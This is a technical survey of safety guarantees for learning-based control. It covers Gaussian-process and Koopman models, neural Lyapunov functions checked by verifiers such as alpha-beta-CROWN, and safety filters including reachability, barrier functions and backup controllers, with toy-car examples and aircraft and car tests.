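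In Schoellig and colleagues' demonstration, the car on the wavy terrain must reach a target without exceeding a speed of 0.6. Its planner keeps the predicted speed plus β standard deviations below this limit. With β = 0, the car broke the limit. Raising β to 2 reduced the violations but increased the trajectory cost. Adding measurements from the stretch that the training data had not covered then lowered the cost without causing violations. This is a sensible way to use uncertainty, but there is no proof to support either the factor of 2 or the linearised covariance. The tutorial also notes that invariant terminal sets are hard to construct for GP models, so engineers often use sampled approximations, backup controllers or soft limits instead.

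### Koopman and kernel models

A *Koopman model* describes a nonlinear plant with linear equations for a longer list of variables. Suppose a car's heading error θ halves at each step, and its new offset is half the old offset plus 2θ². The offset equation is nonlinear in θ. If the engineer adds s = θ² as a third variable, s shrinks by a factor of four at each step and all three equations are linear.

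Steering complicates this by introducing products that involve the action u. For example, if θ⁺ = 0.5θ + u, then s⁺ = 0.25s + θu + u². Most plants also have no complete finite list of variables. *Extended dynamic mode decomposition* (EDMD) uses least squares to fit matrices for a chosen list, and the engineer must bound the errors from finite data and missing variables.

Strässer, Schaller and colleagues (2023), in *Koopman-based feedback design with stability guarantees*, bound the model's error in proportion to the state and the action, then search for a feedback law that stabilizes every system within that bound. With high probability, the controlled system is exponentially stable from any starting state in a computable region. Their analysis assumes that the list of variables is complete, which is rarely true of a real vehicle.

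Bold, Grüne and colleagues (2023) derived a similar error bound for MPC with EDMD models in *Data-driven MPC with stability guarantees using extended dynamic mode decomposition*. They conclude that the closed loop is practically asymptotically stable, assuming the real plant meets the condition used earlier for long horizons, that the cost of returning to the target is small relative to the cost of being away from it.

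A kernel can replace the hand-picked list of variables. In *Kernel-based Koopman approximants for control* (2024), Bold, Philipp and colleagues bound the full approximation error in proportion to the distance from the equilibrium, and prove that if the model is asymptotically stable, the plant is then too. The reasoning resembles that behind the bound |g(x)| ≤ 0.25|x| for the crowned road, where an exact value at the target and a limit on complexity made the error vanish there. Demonstrations in this line of work are mostly simulations of small textbook plants, such as the two-state van der Pol oscillator. The number of points needed to cover the state space densely enough grows with the number of variables, as it does for the grid.

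### Neural networks as models

A neural network does not provide a reliable σ(x) without further work, but engineers can limit how sharply its output changes. If the activation functions have slopes of at most 1, the product of the norms of the weight matrices is a Lipschitz constant for the network. *Spectral normalisation* rescales each matrix during training to keep this product small.

The product of the layers' norms can be a very pessimistic bound on the network's Lipschitz constant. Suppose one layer multiplies its two inputs by 10 and 0.1, and the next multiplies them by 0.1 and 10. Where the activations pass values through unchanged, the two layers together return the original inputs, but the product of their norms is 100. Schoellig and colleagues also describe local bounds on each activation, which keep more information about the network.

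A smooth network can still be wrong. To bound its error at an untested state, the engineer also needs a Lipschitz constant for the plant:

error at x ≤ error at the nearest test point + (L_plant + L_model) × distance.

With a test error of 0.005, both constants equal to 2 and a distance of 0.1, the bound is 0.405. If the network learns only the correction g, and both g and the network have constant 0.25, the bound falls to 0.055, which is a good reason to keep the known physics in the model. But with six variables between −1 and 1, even placing a test point within 0.1 of every state in each variable takes a million points.

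Researchers have found conditions for incremental stability in networks with an internal memory. A simple case is z⁺ = act(Wz + Vu), where z is the memory and act is an activation function. If W has norm at most 0.5, the earlier argument for x⁺ = 0.5x + w applies, and a mismatch of ε per step adds up to at most 2ε, however many steps the model predicts. Schoellig and colleagues cite an MPC design that uses incremental stability to prove recursive feasibility and stability.

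A model with this property cannot represent x⁺ = 2x + u, because the distance between two real trajectories under the same actions doubles at each step. The engineer first has to stabilise the plant with a simple feedback law and then learn a model of the stabilised loop.

The controller can also bring the trajectories together. In *A Robust Task-Level Control Architecture for Learned Dynamical Systems* (Pathak, Aboudonia and colleagues, 2025), a robot uses human demonstrations to learn a motion plan, represented as a Lipschitz function from positions to velocities. A small optimisation adds a correction that shrinks the distance to the planned path exponentially, and an adaptive controller compensates for disturbances. The tests used handwriting movements.

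### Can anyone know the norm?

The GP theorems require a value for B before the machine's first risky action, and Fiedler and colleagues argue that engineers have no reliable way to get one. They studied SafeOpt, an algorithm that tunes controllers by trying them on the real machine. SafeOpt fits a GP to the measured scores and tries only settings that the GP predicts will, with high probability, score above a safety threshold.

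They ran SafeOpt 10,000 times on one function with three choices of β. The target failure probability for the formula was 1%.

| Choice of β | Runs with an unsafe trial |
|---|---|
| fixed at 2 | 2,862 |
| formula with a norm of 2.5, which was too low | 1,338 |
| formula with the true norm | 0 |

Published implementations have used fixed values of 2, 3 or 4, but the formula gives at least 13 for a norm of 10, noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 and a GP with the correct noise variance. The experiment supports both parts of the objection, since the theorem works when its assumption holds and fails badly when someone guesses the norm.

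Data can show that a guessed bound B on the norm is too low but can never confirm that it is high enough. On the crowned road with ℓ = 2, a measurement of g(0.8) = 0.3 would refute B = 0.5, because every function through that point and g(0) = 0 has a norm of at least 0.78. But a function with a much larger norm could pass through the same two points. Fiedler and colleagues reviewed the known formulas for the norm and found none that gives a numerical upper limit from ordinary engineering knowledge.

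Choosing a very large B doesn't solve the problem. With B = 1.5, the controller u = −1.5x fails the Lyapunov test at every offset, so the car would have no certified region in which to start learning.

One proposal uses a Lipschitz constant L and a noise limit E for safety, and uses the Gaussian process (GP) only to choose promising experiments. If a setting has the measured score y, another setting at distance d is safe to try when y − E − Ld is at least the threshold. Suppose a gain of 2.5 scores 0.5, the threshold is 0, E is 0.1 and L is 2 per unit of gain. Any gain between 2.3 and 2.7 is then safe to try. The guarantee is deterministic, and a wrong kernel can only slow the search.

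The same idea works for the plant's motion. If the road's push can't change by more than 0.25 per unit of offset, then g(0.8) = 0 implies |g(0.9)| ≤ 0.025. This is about three times the GP's bound of 0.008, but a road engineer could judge the assumption from the shape of the road. *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* (Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe, 2025) suggests physical knowledge and accurate simulations as sources for L. Estimating L from trials is circular, because the trials already have to be safe. SafeOpt's proof that the search eventually finds the best safely reachable setting doesn't carry over to the Lipschitz version, although that version explored well in the paper's simulations.

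*PACSBO* (2024) proposed estimating the norm from the data during the search. Tokmak, Krishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces*, added a guarantee. Their method generates random functions that fit the measurements, calculates their norms and uses one of the largest as B. Their theorem requires 93 random functions to give 95% confidence that B is large enough with 95% probability. They tested the method in robot simulations and on a real inverted pendulum.

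The number 93 doesn't depend on the plant, so the result relies heavily on the theorem's main assumption, that the true function's norm behaves like another draw from the distribution of the random functions' norms. The user influences that distribution by choosing the range of the random coefficients. An unusual road with a sharp edge might not resemble any of the samples, and this theorem, unlike the earlier one, doesn't protect against an adversarial function. The method is better than an arbitrary guess, but it replaces an unknown number with an assumption that seems just as hard to check.

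As of 2026, Schoellig and colleagues still describe confidence regions for GP models as often difficult to obtain or too conservative in practice. They mention sampling-based safety margins as a way to avoid these problems. Those margins make controllers more usable, but each sampled plant still comes from the engineer's model of what the real plant might be.

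## Neural networks as controllers and as stability proofs

The examples so far have each relied on a guessed Lyapunov function, such as V = |x|. Good guesses are hard to find for a drone with six state variables, so researchers train a neural network to serve as V, often together with a second network that serves as the controller. Training alone doesn't guarantee that V falls at every state, so engineers use a *verifier*, a program that tries to prove the decrease over a whole region. Verifiers can now do this for small networks that steer simulated drones. These proofs apply to a model of the drone, and extending them to the real machine still requires a bound on the model's error.

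### Training against counterexamples

Take the plant x⁺ = 2x + u without steering limits, and suppose that training has produced this controller for x ≥ 0:

u = −1.5x + 1.05 ReLU(x − 0.3) − 1.05 ReLU(x − 0.6)

ReLU(z), the *rectified linear unit*, equals z if z is positive and 0 otherwise. (For negative offsets, the controller steers in mirror image.) With V = |x|, one step from a positive offset lowers V by

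D(x) = 0.5x − 1.05 ReLU(x − 0.3) + 1.05 ReLU(x − 0.6).

An engineer computes D at ten offsets, 0.05, 0.15 and so on up to 0.95, and gets a positive number every time. But D is negative between 0.573 and 0.63, and none of the ten offsets lies there. A car that starts at 0.9 moves to 0.765, 0.698 and 0.664, and ends up at 0.63 instead of the lane centre. Testing more closely spaced offsets would find this negative interval, but a network with more neurons can have much narrower ones.

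A directed search works better than fixed test points. It starts at 0.55, moves in the direction that lowers D, and reaches 0.6, where D is −0.015. The engineer adds this state, called a *counterexample*, to the training data and retrains with a penalty on every state where V doesn't fall fast enough. If the new controller has 0.9 in place of both 1.05s, D(0.6) rises to 0.03 and the search finds no more counterexamples.

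The search could have missed a point where D ≤ 0, so the verifier tries to prove D > 0 for the whole region. If it finds a counterexample, training starts again. If it runs out of time, the engineer still doesn't know whether the controller works. In *Neural Lyapunov Control*, Chang, Roohi and Gao (2019) trained controllers and Lyapunov functions together this way.

### Why a grid is not enough

The grid that Berkenkamp and colleagues used gives a proof, but it becomes too large as the number of state variables grows. With 100 points per axis, a system with six state variables needs 100⁶ = 10¹² points, and one with twelve needs 10²⁴.

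Modern verifiers compute a bound for a whole box of states at once. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) explains how α,β-CROWN does this. The verifier treats the plant, the controller and V as one chain of simple operations, such as additions and ReLUs, and derives a linear lower bound on the final result.

The retrained controller is small enough to do this by hand. Its decrease is

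D(x) = 0.5x − 0.9 ReLU(x − 0.3) + 0.9 ReLU(x − 0.6),

and the box is the interval from 0.1 to 0.9. The crudest method bounds each term separately. The first is at least 0.05, the second at least −0.54 and the third at least 0, so D is at least −0.49. This bound is poor because it uses x = 0.1 in one term and x = 0.9 in another.

Straight lines avoid this inconsistency. On this interval, ReLU(x − 0.3) never rises above the line 0.75(x − 0.1), which joins its two end points, and ReLU(x − 0.6) is never below 0. So

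D(x) ≥ 0.5x − 0.675(x − 0.1) = 0.0675 − 0.175x.

The lowest value of this line on the box is −0.09, which is closer to the true minimum of 0.03 but still negative, so it proves nothing. The verifier then splits the box at 0.5 and bounds each half separately, a method called *branch-and-bound*.

| Box | What the verifier knows | Lower bound on D |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 to 0.9 | both ReLUs may be on or off | −0.09 |
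| 0.1 to 0.5 | the second ReLU is off | 0.05 |
| 0.5 to 0.9 | the first ReLU is on | 0.03 |

Bounding the last box also requires a line that stays below the second ReLU. Any line α(x − 0.6) with α between 0 and 1 works. Setting α = 0 gives a bound of −0.09 and α = 1 gives −0.02, but α = 4/9 gives 0.03, the exact minimum over the box. The α in the verifier's name refers to these adjustable slopes, which the program tunes automatically. The β refers to a way of using facts such as "this ReLU is on" to tighten the bounds after a split.

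According to Li and colleagues, a graphics processor can handle tens of thousands of boxes at once. The verifier splits boxes only where it has to, so regions where V falls by a wide margin need few of them. This makes six dimensions manageable in practice, although in the worst case the number of boxes still grows exponentially with the dimension.

### What a proof over a box covers

V is zero at the target and can't fall any further, so a verifier can't prove a strict decrease there. Verifiers that work with bounds also have trouble just around it. Li and colleagues' example code therefore allows a small tolerance:

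V(x⁺) − V(x) + 0.1V(x) < 10⁻⁶

This is the same as V(x⁺) < 0.9V(x) + 10⁻⁶, so V eventually drops to 10⁻⁵ or less as long as the state stays in the box. For V = x², the car ends up within about 0.003 of the centre, which is called practical stability. To prove convergence to the target itself, the engineer needs a separate argument for the region immediately around it, usually based on a linear approximation of the loop.

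The state may also leave the box. In the earlier car example, V = |offset| + 8|heading error| falls at every state except the target, and the verifier checks the box where both errors are at most 1. If the car starts with an offset of 0 and a heading error of 1, its next offset is 2, which is outside the box. So the proof covers only the set V ≤ 1, which lies inside the box and which the car can't leave. This set takes up one sixteenth of the box. Researchers put much of their effort into training V to make the certified set larger.

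### From a pendulum to a drone

Chang and colleagues used dReal, a general-purpose solver for nonlinear formulas, on test systems including an inverted pendulum with two state variables. Dai, Landry and colleagues (2021), in *Lyapunov-stable neural-network control*, turned the check into a mixed-integer program, an optimisation problem in which each ReLU becomes an on/off variable. They applied it to a pendulum, a drone that moves in a vertical plane (six state variables) and one that moves in three dimensions (twelve). Li and colleagues consider both kinds of solver hard to scale, partly because they make little use of graphics processors.

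Yang, Dai and colleagues (2024) dropped these solvers in *Lyapunov-stable Neural Control for State and Output Feedback*. They searched for counterexamples with fast gradient methods during training and ran the verifier α,β-CROWN at the end. They also certified controllers that work from partial measurements, with another network estimating the rest of the state. In *Certified Training with Branch-and-Bound* (2024), Shi and colleagues added the verifier's bounds to the training penalty to make the trained networks easier to verify. For the planar drone, they reported verification more than five times as fast as with the earlier method, and a certified region 16 times as large.

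The planar drone is also the subject of a benchmark in the yearly competition for neural network verifiers, where the organisers run all tools on cloud computers of equal cost. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes the benchmark's 80 tasks. In each task, the tools check whether the Lyapunov conditions hold in a randomly chosen ring of states, c₁ < V(x) < c₂. The benchmark models the drone's dynamics with a small ReLU network trained to approximate the usual equations of motion. Its networks have six inputs and 275 parameters, far fewer than a network that processes camera images.

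In 2025, α,β-CROWN solved all 80 tasks, with 68 proofs and 12 counterexamples. It was the only tool with a result on this benchmark, and its developers had proposed the tasks. A counterexample counts as a solution, so the tool got a perfect score even though the drone's controller failed the check in 12 rings. The developers also state that a new method for discarding parts of boxes cuts the running time of such Lyapunov proofs by more than half.

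For the 2026 competition, enough teams voted for the benchmark to move it into the main part. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, give time limits totalling 0.6 hours for the 80 tasks, or about 27 seconds per task. α,β-CROWN came first of 13 tools overall, with 2,344 of 2,400 possible points. It lost all the missing points on three unrelated benchmarks, so no other tool can have beaten it on the Lyapunov tasks.

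### When verifiers disagree

Verifiers are complicated programs and can produce wrong results. The 2025 competition included 50 tasks with deliberately hidden counterexamples, for which no valid proof exists. NeuralSAT, which finished second overall, reported proofs for 12 of them, and another tool, CORA, reported proofs for 18. The task designers regard any such proof as a likely sign of a bug.

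Some disagreements between tools may be due to rounding. On 50 adaptive cruise control tasks in 2026, α,β-CROWN reported 34 proofs and 16 counterexamples, but two other tools each reported 17 counterexamples, so at least one task had a proof from α,β-CROWN and a counterexample from another tool. The competition's rules permit this, since the organisers accept counterexamples that miss an output condition by up to 10⁻⁴ but don't count them as evidence against a proof.

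An engineer can guard against rounding by proving a slightly stronger condition, such as D > 0.001 instead of D > 0. To guard against bugs, Ladner and colleagues want verifiers eventually to output proofs that a separate program can check. Such proofs seem increasingly worthwhile. Two developers built the verifier Vibecheck, the runner-up in 2026, in about two months with an AI coding assistant. It gave no wrong answers in the main part of the competition, but few people will want to base a safety argument on that alone.

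### From a stable model to a stable plant

Even a flawless verifier proves facts only about the model it is given. The retrained controller is provably stable for x⁺ = 2x + u. Suppose the real car's steering is 5% weaker, so that x⁺ = 2x + 0.95u. From an offset of 0.6, the controller applies −0.63 and the car moves to 0.6015, so V rises. A car that starts at 0.9 comes to rest near 0.604 instead of at the centre.

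The engineers could have prevented this by treating the steering strength b as another input and asking for a proof that covers a range of values. The proof would succeed for 0.96 ≤ b ≤ 1 and fail at 0.95, so they would know how accurately they need to measure b. But each uncertain coefficient adds a dimension to the boxes, and the 2025 and 2026 Lyapunov benchmark has no uncertain coefficients as inputs.

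Another line of work builds stability into the model. Kolter and Manek (2019), in *Learning Stable Deep Dynamics Models*, train one network f̂ to predict how fast and in which direction the state moves, and another to serve as V. The model then uses a corrected prediction:

f(x) = f̂(x) − ∇V(x) · ReLU(∇V(x)·f̂(x) + αV(x)) / ‖∇V(x)‖²

∇V points in the direction in which V rises fastest. If V already falls at a rate of at least αV, the ReLU is zero and the dynamics are unchanged. Otherwise, the correction subtracts just enough of the motion along ∇V to make V fall at that rate. Every model of this form is stable, even before training, so its stability does not need separate verification.

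Making the learned model stable doesn't make the plant stable. For the unstable plant dx/dt = x, with V = x² and α = 1, a network that fits the data perfectly gives f̂ = x. The correction subtracts 1.5x, so the final model is dx/dt = −0.5x. This model predicts a smooth return to the target, but the plant moves away from it exponentially.

In this case, a test on recorded data would reveal the mistake. In general, a stable model guarantees a stable plant only if the model's error has a proportional bound, as described earlier. Here the error must stay below 0.5|x|. Kolter and Manek's construction is still useful for predicting systems that engineers already know to be stable, such as a pendulum with friction. *Data-driven Control with Inherent Lyapunov Stability* (Min, Richards and Azizan, 2023) extends it to learn a controller as well, but the guarantee by construction again applies to the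 learned model.

### A stable surrogate as a training target

Pauli and Barreau (2026), in *Joint Learning of Control Lyapunov Functions and Controllers via Stable-by-Design Surrogates*, use the same correction, but they assume the plant's equations are known and use the corrected version only as a training target.

Their Lyapunov function is V(x) = ‖G(x) − G(0)‖², where G is a network built to change every distance by a factor between μ and L. This keeps V between μ²|x|² and L²|x|², makes it positive everywhere except at the target, and rules out other low points where the state could get stuck. The only condition left to prove is that V decreases along the system's trajectories.

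The controller is a linear feedback −Kx plus a correction that acts only where the linear part doesn't lower V fast enough. A further network, ω(x), sets the desired speed of descent. Let s(x) be the speed at which the closed loop moves the state up the slope of V, so that s is negative when V falls. The stable surrogate is the same closed loop after removing any excess upward motion, and its distance from the real loop is

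e(x) = ReLU(s(x) + ω(x)).

Training minimizes the average of e² over sampled states. Pauli and Barreau prove that the loop converges exponentially within some radius r of the target, because the linear feedback dominates there. They also prove that it converges from everywhere else if e(x) < ω(x) at every state outside that radius.

The engineer has to check this last condition after training. Since e is either zero or s + ω, it is smaller than ω exactly when s is negative, which means that V is decreasing. The condition is therefore the ordinary Lyapunov decrease, and the method makes it more likely to hold but no easier to prove. It also has to hold at arbitrarily large distances, whereas training samples come from a bounded region and verifiers work on bounded boxes. The theorem shows that a suitable r exists but doesn't give its value.

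Pauli and Barreau tested the method on two simulated plants with two state variables each but did not formally verify the condition for either. A check on a grid found violations only close to the target. Violations within the radius r would be harmless, but without a value for r, one can't tell whether these fall within it. The controllers did perform well. On the first plant, linear feedback returned the state to the target from 4 of 12 starting points in the training region, while the learned controller did so from all 12. The learned controller also succeeded from all 12 starting points outside that region in each of five training runs.

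The size of the actions is a greater worry. On the second plant, the fastest version of the learned controller reached a peak action of 8,614, compared with 16.9 for linear feedback. Specifying a slower descent far from the target reduced the peak to 28.7. The theory does not yet include limits on the actions, and with them convergence from every state may be impossible, as it is for the toy car.

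### Networks that imitate a planner

Some engineers train a network to imitate an MPC planner because the planner is too slow for a small onboard computer. They run the planner in advance on many states and train the network to reproduce the first action of each plan.

For the toy plant with |u| ≤ 1, the two-step planner from the earlier section applies −1.62x, cut off at −1 and 1. Two ReLUs reproduce this exactly:

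u = 1 − ReLU(1.62x + 1) + ReLU(1.62x − 1)

More generally, if the plant is linear, the cost quadratic and the limits linear, the planner's action is a *piecewise affine* function of the state, meaning that it follows a different linear formula (plus a constant) in each of finitely many regions. A large enough ReLU network could represent this function exactly. But the number of regions can grow very quickly with the horizon and the number of limits, so engineers usually use a smaller network that only approximates it.

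An error of up to η in the action has the same effect on the toy plant as a gust of up to η. With η = 0.1, the network may apply −0.9 at x = 0.95, where the planner would apply −1. The car moves to 1, and from there full steering can only hold it in place. The limit on offsets from which recovery is certain falls from 1 to 0.9, and the final offset can be as large as 0.16.

This suggests a way to set the permitted error. A tube planner designed for disturbances of up to 0.05 can tolerate gusts of up to 0.02 together with a network error of up to 0.03. Hertneck, Köhler and colleagues (2018) used this approach in *Learning an Approximate Model Predictive Controller with Guarantees*, designing the planner to withstand a given error in its actions, training the network, and then testing on simulated runs whether the network's error stayed within that limit.

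Such a test gives only a statistical guarantee. If 3,000 runs from randomly chosen starting states all stay within the limit, then with 95% confidence at most about 0.1% of starting states lead to a violation. This holds only for starting states drawn in the same way as in the test. The guarantee is weaker than a Lyapunov proof, but the test also works for networks too large for a verifier. If the network is small enough, the engineer can ignore the planner and verify the network's closed loop like that of any other controller.

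Li and colleagues also use α,β-CROWN as the planner's optimiser. It then returns a plan and a proven lower bound on the objective it minimises, which limits how far the plan can be from optimal. But the plan is optimised for the learned model, and Tian and colleagues found that a thorough search can exploit a learned model's errors, so a proof of optimality is not evidence that the plan will work.

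### What no verifier can decide

All these methods need a candidate V. No program can replace them by deciding, for any plant and any ReLU controller, whether the loop is stable. Blondel, Bournez and colleagues (2001), in *The Stability of Saturated Linear Dynamical Systems is Undecidable*, proved that no algorithm can decide, for every continuous piecewise affine system with three state variables, whether it is globally asymptotically stable. They proved the same for systems of the form x⁺ = sat(Ax) with any number of variables, where sat limits each variable to the range from −1 to 1.

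ReLU controllers can produce exactly these systems. Take several copies of the toy plant, each with its own steering, and apply u = sat(Ax) − 2x. This controller is a ReLU network, because

sat(z) = ReLU(z + 1) − ReLU(z − 1) − 1

and −2x = 2 ReLU(−x) − 2 ReLU(x). The closed loop is then x⁺ = sat(Ax). The theorem's proof works by building a computer into such a system. The digits of the state variables store the computer's memory, and each step of the system carries out part of an instruction. All trajectories reach the target exactly when the program stops whatever the memory contains at the start, and no algorithm can decide that for every program.

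Stability can be undecidable even in a bounded region, as it is for the system x⁺ = sat(Ax), where every variable lies between −1 and 1 after the first step. Verification is possible because, with a candidate V, only single steps need checking. If the plant, the controller and V are all ReLU networks, they divide a box into finitely many pieces on which everything is affine, at most 2ⁿ of them for n neurons. Checking that V decreases on one piece is a linear optimisation problem, so the full check always ends, though it may take very long.

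What remains out of reach is a method that always finds a suitable V or else shows that the loop is unstable.

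## Safe sets and safety filters

A network too large to verify can still steer a car safely if a simpler component, called a *safety filter*, checks each action before the car executes it. The filter allows an action if the car could still recover afterwards, and otherwise changes it. Hsu, Hu and Fisac (2023), in *The Safety Filter*, show that a perfect filter exists in principle. It overrides an action only if the car would otherwise leave the *maximal safe set*, which is the set of all states from which some controller could keep the car within its limits forever. With such a filter, engineers could train the network for speed and comfort alone, and the filtered network could still match the best safe controller.

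The maximal safe set is usually smaller than the set of states within the limits, as in the earlier example of the car that started at x = 1.1. Suppose the toy plant x⁺ = 2x + bu has lane edges at |x| = 1 and weaker steering than before, with |u| ≤ 0.5. From an offset x > 0, full corrective steering moves the car to 2x − 0.5b, which exceeds x whenever x > 0.5b. For b = 1, the car can therefore stay in the lane only from offsets up to 0.5, half the distance to the lane edge.

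Now suppose the filter's learned model has b = 1, but the true value is 0.8. The filter certifies x = 0.45, although the car can recover only from offsets up to 0.4. Under full corrective steering, the next offsets are 0.5, 0.6, 0.8 and 1.2. An adaptive controller could calculate the true b after the first step, but by then the car could no longer recover. If the car had started from x = 0.3, the correction would have come in time.

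### Working backwards from the lane edge

*Hamilton–Jacobi (HJ) reachability* computes the maximal safe set directly. Let ℓ(x) be the distance to the nearest limit, here 1 − |x|, and let V₀ = ℓ. The computation then repeats

Vₖ₊₁(x) = min{ℓ(x), max_u min_d Vₖ(f(x, u, d))},

where the controller chooses u to maximise the margin and an imaginary opponent chooses the disturbance d to minimise it. Vₖ(x) is the smallest margin over the next k steps if both play perfectly. States with Vₖ(x) ≥ 0 can stay within the limits for k steps.

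For the toy plant with b = 1 and no disturbance, the set of these states first extends to |x| = 1, then shrinks to 0.75, 0.625, 0.5625 and so on towards 0.5. Stopping early is risky because a car at 0.55 passes the three-step check, but even with full steering it moves to 0.6, where the same check fails. The computation has to run until the set stops shrinking, or until a margin can cover the shrinkage that remains.

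The usual method stores V on a grid, but the grid would be far too large for a car model with eight state variables, so researchers train networks to approximate V instead. *Boundary Sampling to Learn Predictive Safety Filters via Pontryagin's Maximum Principle* (2026) reduces the training data needed by generating trajectories along the boundary of the safe set, where accuracy matters most. But a network's errors can cause unsafe states to be classified as safe, so the approximation no longer proves that a state is safe.

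### Barrier functions

A *control barrier function* h is positive inside a safe set, zero on its boundary and negative outside. The filter looks for the action closest to the proposed one, u_des, that doesn't use up the margin too quickly:

minimise |u − u_des|² subject to h(x⁺) ≥ (1 − γ)h(x), with 0 < γ ≤ 1.

The margin h can lose at most a fraction γ of its value per step, so it never becomes negative. For the toy plant, h = 0.5 − |x| works because at every offset up to 0.5 some permitted action satisfies the condition. At x = 0.4 with γ = 0.5, the next offset can be at most 0.45, so the filter changes a proposed action of −0.1 to −0.35.

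The lane edge itself, h = 1 − |x|, is not a valid barrier function, because at x = 0.9 the best reachable offset is 1.3 and no permitted action satisfies the condition. Finding a valid h is the main difficulty with barrier functions. Once h is known, the online problem is small, and in continuous time it is a quadratic program if the action enters the equations of motion linearly. Schoellig and colleagues point out that an HJ value function can serve as h.

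Such filters can be very effective even when the driving policy is poor. *A Real-Time Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filter for Motion Planning* (2025) applied one to a deliberately undertrained policy in four traffic scenarios. The policy alone hit the road boundary 28.6, 26.2, 11.0 and 7.0 times on average, and adding the filter eliminated the collisions. However, road boundaries are stationary, which makes them much easier to handle than other cars.

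### Planning an escape at every step

In *Safe exploration of nonlinear dynamical systems*, Wabersich and Zeilinger (2018) use a *predictive safety filter* that looks for a plan u₀, …, u_{N−1} that minimises |u₀ − u_des|, respects all limits and ends in a small terminal set where a known controller can take over. This avoids computing a large safe set in advance. The method resembles MPC, except that the objective concerns only the first action, and the remaining actions serve as a backup plan for reaching the terminal set safely.

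In the toy plant, the controller u = −1.5x is safe within |x| ≤ 0.25, so this interval can be the terminal set. At x = 0.4 with a two-step plan, the filter changes the input from −0.1 to −0.425. With a five-step plan, it changes the input only to −0.316, because the car has more time to return to the terminal set. The filter must solve this planning problem at every control step, and for a nonlinear plant the solver may fail to find a plan even when one exists. In that case, the software follows the rest of the last successful plan and then switches to the terminal controller.

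### A verified backup

The *Simplex architecture*, which Lui Sha and colleagues developed in the 1990s, pairs a complex controller with a simple, verified one. A monitor switches to the simple controller before the system leaves the region from which it can recover. F-16 fighters use this idea to avoid hitting the ground. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (Singletary, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) describes how the aircraft's ground collision avoidance system rolls the wings level and pulls up when it predicts an impact.

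*Model predictive shielding* replaces the precomputed region with a simulation of one step of the proposed action followed by the backup controller. It accepts the action only if the whole run is safe. For the toy plant at x = 0.4, the action −0.1 leads to 0.7, from which no backup can recover, so the shield applies the backup's full steering of −0.5. The filter allows fewer actions when the backup steers more gently. If engineers had verified only a controller that steers with at most 0.3, the filter could not certify any offset beyond 0.3. *Backup-Based Safety Filters* (2026) compares three designs of this family by the states in which each leaves the original controller's action unchanged.

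| Filter | What engineers must supply | Where the cost lies | Action for a proposed −0.1 at x = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| HJ reachability | model and disturbance bound everywhere | grid, exponential in the number of states | −0.3 |
| Barrier function, γ = 0.5 | model and a valid h | finding h | −0.35 |
| Predictive filter, five steps | model and a small terminal set | planning at every step | −0.32 |
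| Shielding | model and a safe backup | one simulation per step | −0.5 |

In *Learning from Demonstrations Meets Symbolic Control*, Kumar, Anand and colleagues (2026) divide a robot's positions and velocities into cells and compute a backup that avoids obstacles and reaches the goal in finite time. The backup overrides motions the robot has learned from demonstrations when they would make it hit an obstacle or miss the goal. The guarantee requires bounds on disturbances and measurement errors, and the number of cells grows exponentially with the state dimension, as it does for HJ grids.

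### The price of robustness

If engineers know only that b lies between 0.8 and 1, each filter has to allow for the worst case. In HJ reachability, the imaginary opponent chooses b. A barrier filter's condition must hold for every possible next state, and a shield must verify that its backup works for every b in the interval. This restricts both the states in which the car may drive and the actions it may take there.

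| Assumption | Largest certified offset | Permitted actions at x = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| b = 1 exactly | 0.5 | −0.5 to −0.1 |
| b between 0.8 and 1 | 0.4 | −0.5 to −0.25 |
| the same, with gusts up to 0.05 | 0.35 | −0.5 to −0.375 |

At x = 0.3, the uncertainty and the gusts together remove more than two thirds of the permitted range. The upper end of the interval for b can also limit steering. At the lane centre, the filter must block steering beyond 0.4, because with b = 1 such steering could carry the car past x = 0.4, where recovery is no longer certain if b can drop to 0.8.

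A predictive filter narrows its limits with each step of the plan because prediction errors accumulate. If it plans a fixed sequence of actions for the toy plant with gusts of up to 0.05, the terminal set of ±0.25 has no room left after three steps. The tube described earlier avoids this, but its corrections use 0.15 of the available steering of 0.5. For a model learned from data, Wabersich and Zeilinger add a constraint that keeps the plan away from states and actions where the model is too uncertain, so the learner can explore only cautiously.

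They also require that, with a given probability, the system stays within its limits at all times. A separate guarantee for each step would be far weaker. At ten steps per second, an independent failure probability of 0.1% per step makes a failure within an hour virtually certain.

### A fighter jet and a car at the limit of grip

In 2021, *A predictive safety filter for learning-based racing control* described many demonstrations as involving small or nearly linear systems operated conservatively. Recent tests have been much more demanding.

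Singletary and colleagues put a filter on the X-62 VISTA, a modified F-16. In September 2024, they flew 14 test points over five flights, with a pilot who deliberately attacked the limits. The backup manoeuvre was a level 180-degree turn. At each moment, the software predicted the turn and calculated the smallest safety margin h_I along it, including whether it ended in a safe state. It then blended the two commands:

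u = (1 − λ)u_pilot + λu_backup, with λ = exp(−β max{0, h_I}).

The backup controller's weight, λ, is almost zero far from the limits, so the pilot flies normally, and it reaches one at the boundary, where the backup takes over completely. Blending the commands this way avoids both solving an optimisation problem online and switching abruptly to the backup.

The aircraft stayed between an altitude floor of 18,700 feet and a ceiling of 22,700 feet, and it kept out of a restricted area while the pilot tried to roll towards it. The software limited the commanded load to between 0.2 and 4 g, but the measured load exceeded those limits by fractions of a g because the real actuators were more complicated than the first-order lag in the model. The model also left out changes in airspeed, and the aircraft lost speed rapidly in some tests. Near the floor, the filter intervened earlier than necessary,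 and as the pilot pushed against it, the aircraft bobbed up and down. These engineering problems look manageable, but the paper's claim that the filter enforced the limits in all tests is slightly too strong.

Sahin, Yazoglu and colleagues (2026), in *Context-Conditioned Hamilton–Jacobi Reachability for Adaptive Safety Filtering*, tested a learned safety filter on a full-size electric car. Their network approximates the HJ value function of a car model with eight state variables. Its inputs include the road boundaries ahead and the assumed tyre friction, so engineers don't have to retrain the network for each track. At every step, the filter tests 129 candidate actions and applies the one closest to the driver's command that keeps enough safety margin. If none passes, a learned recovery controller takes over.

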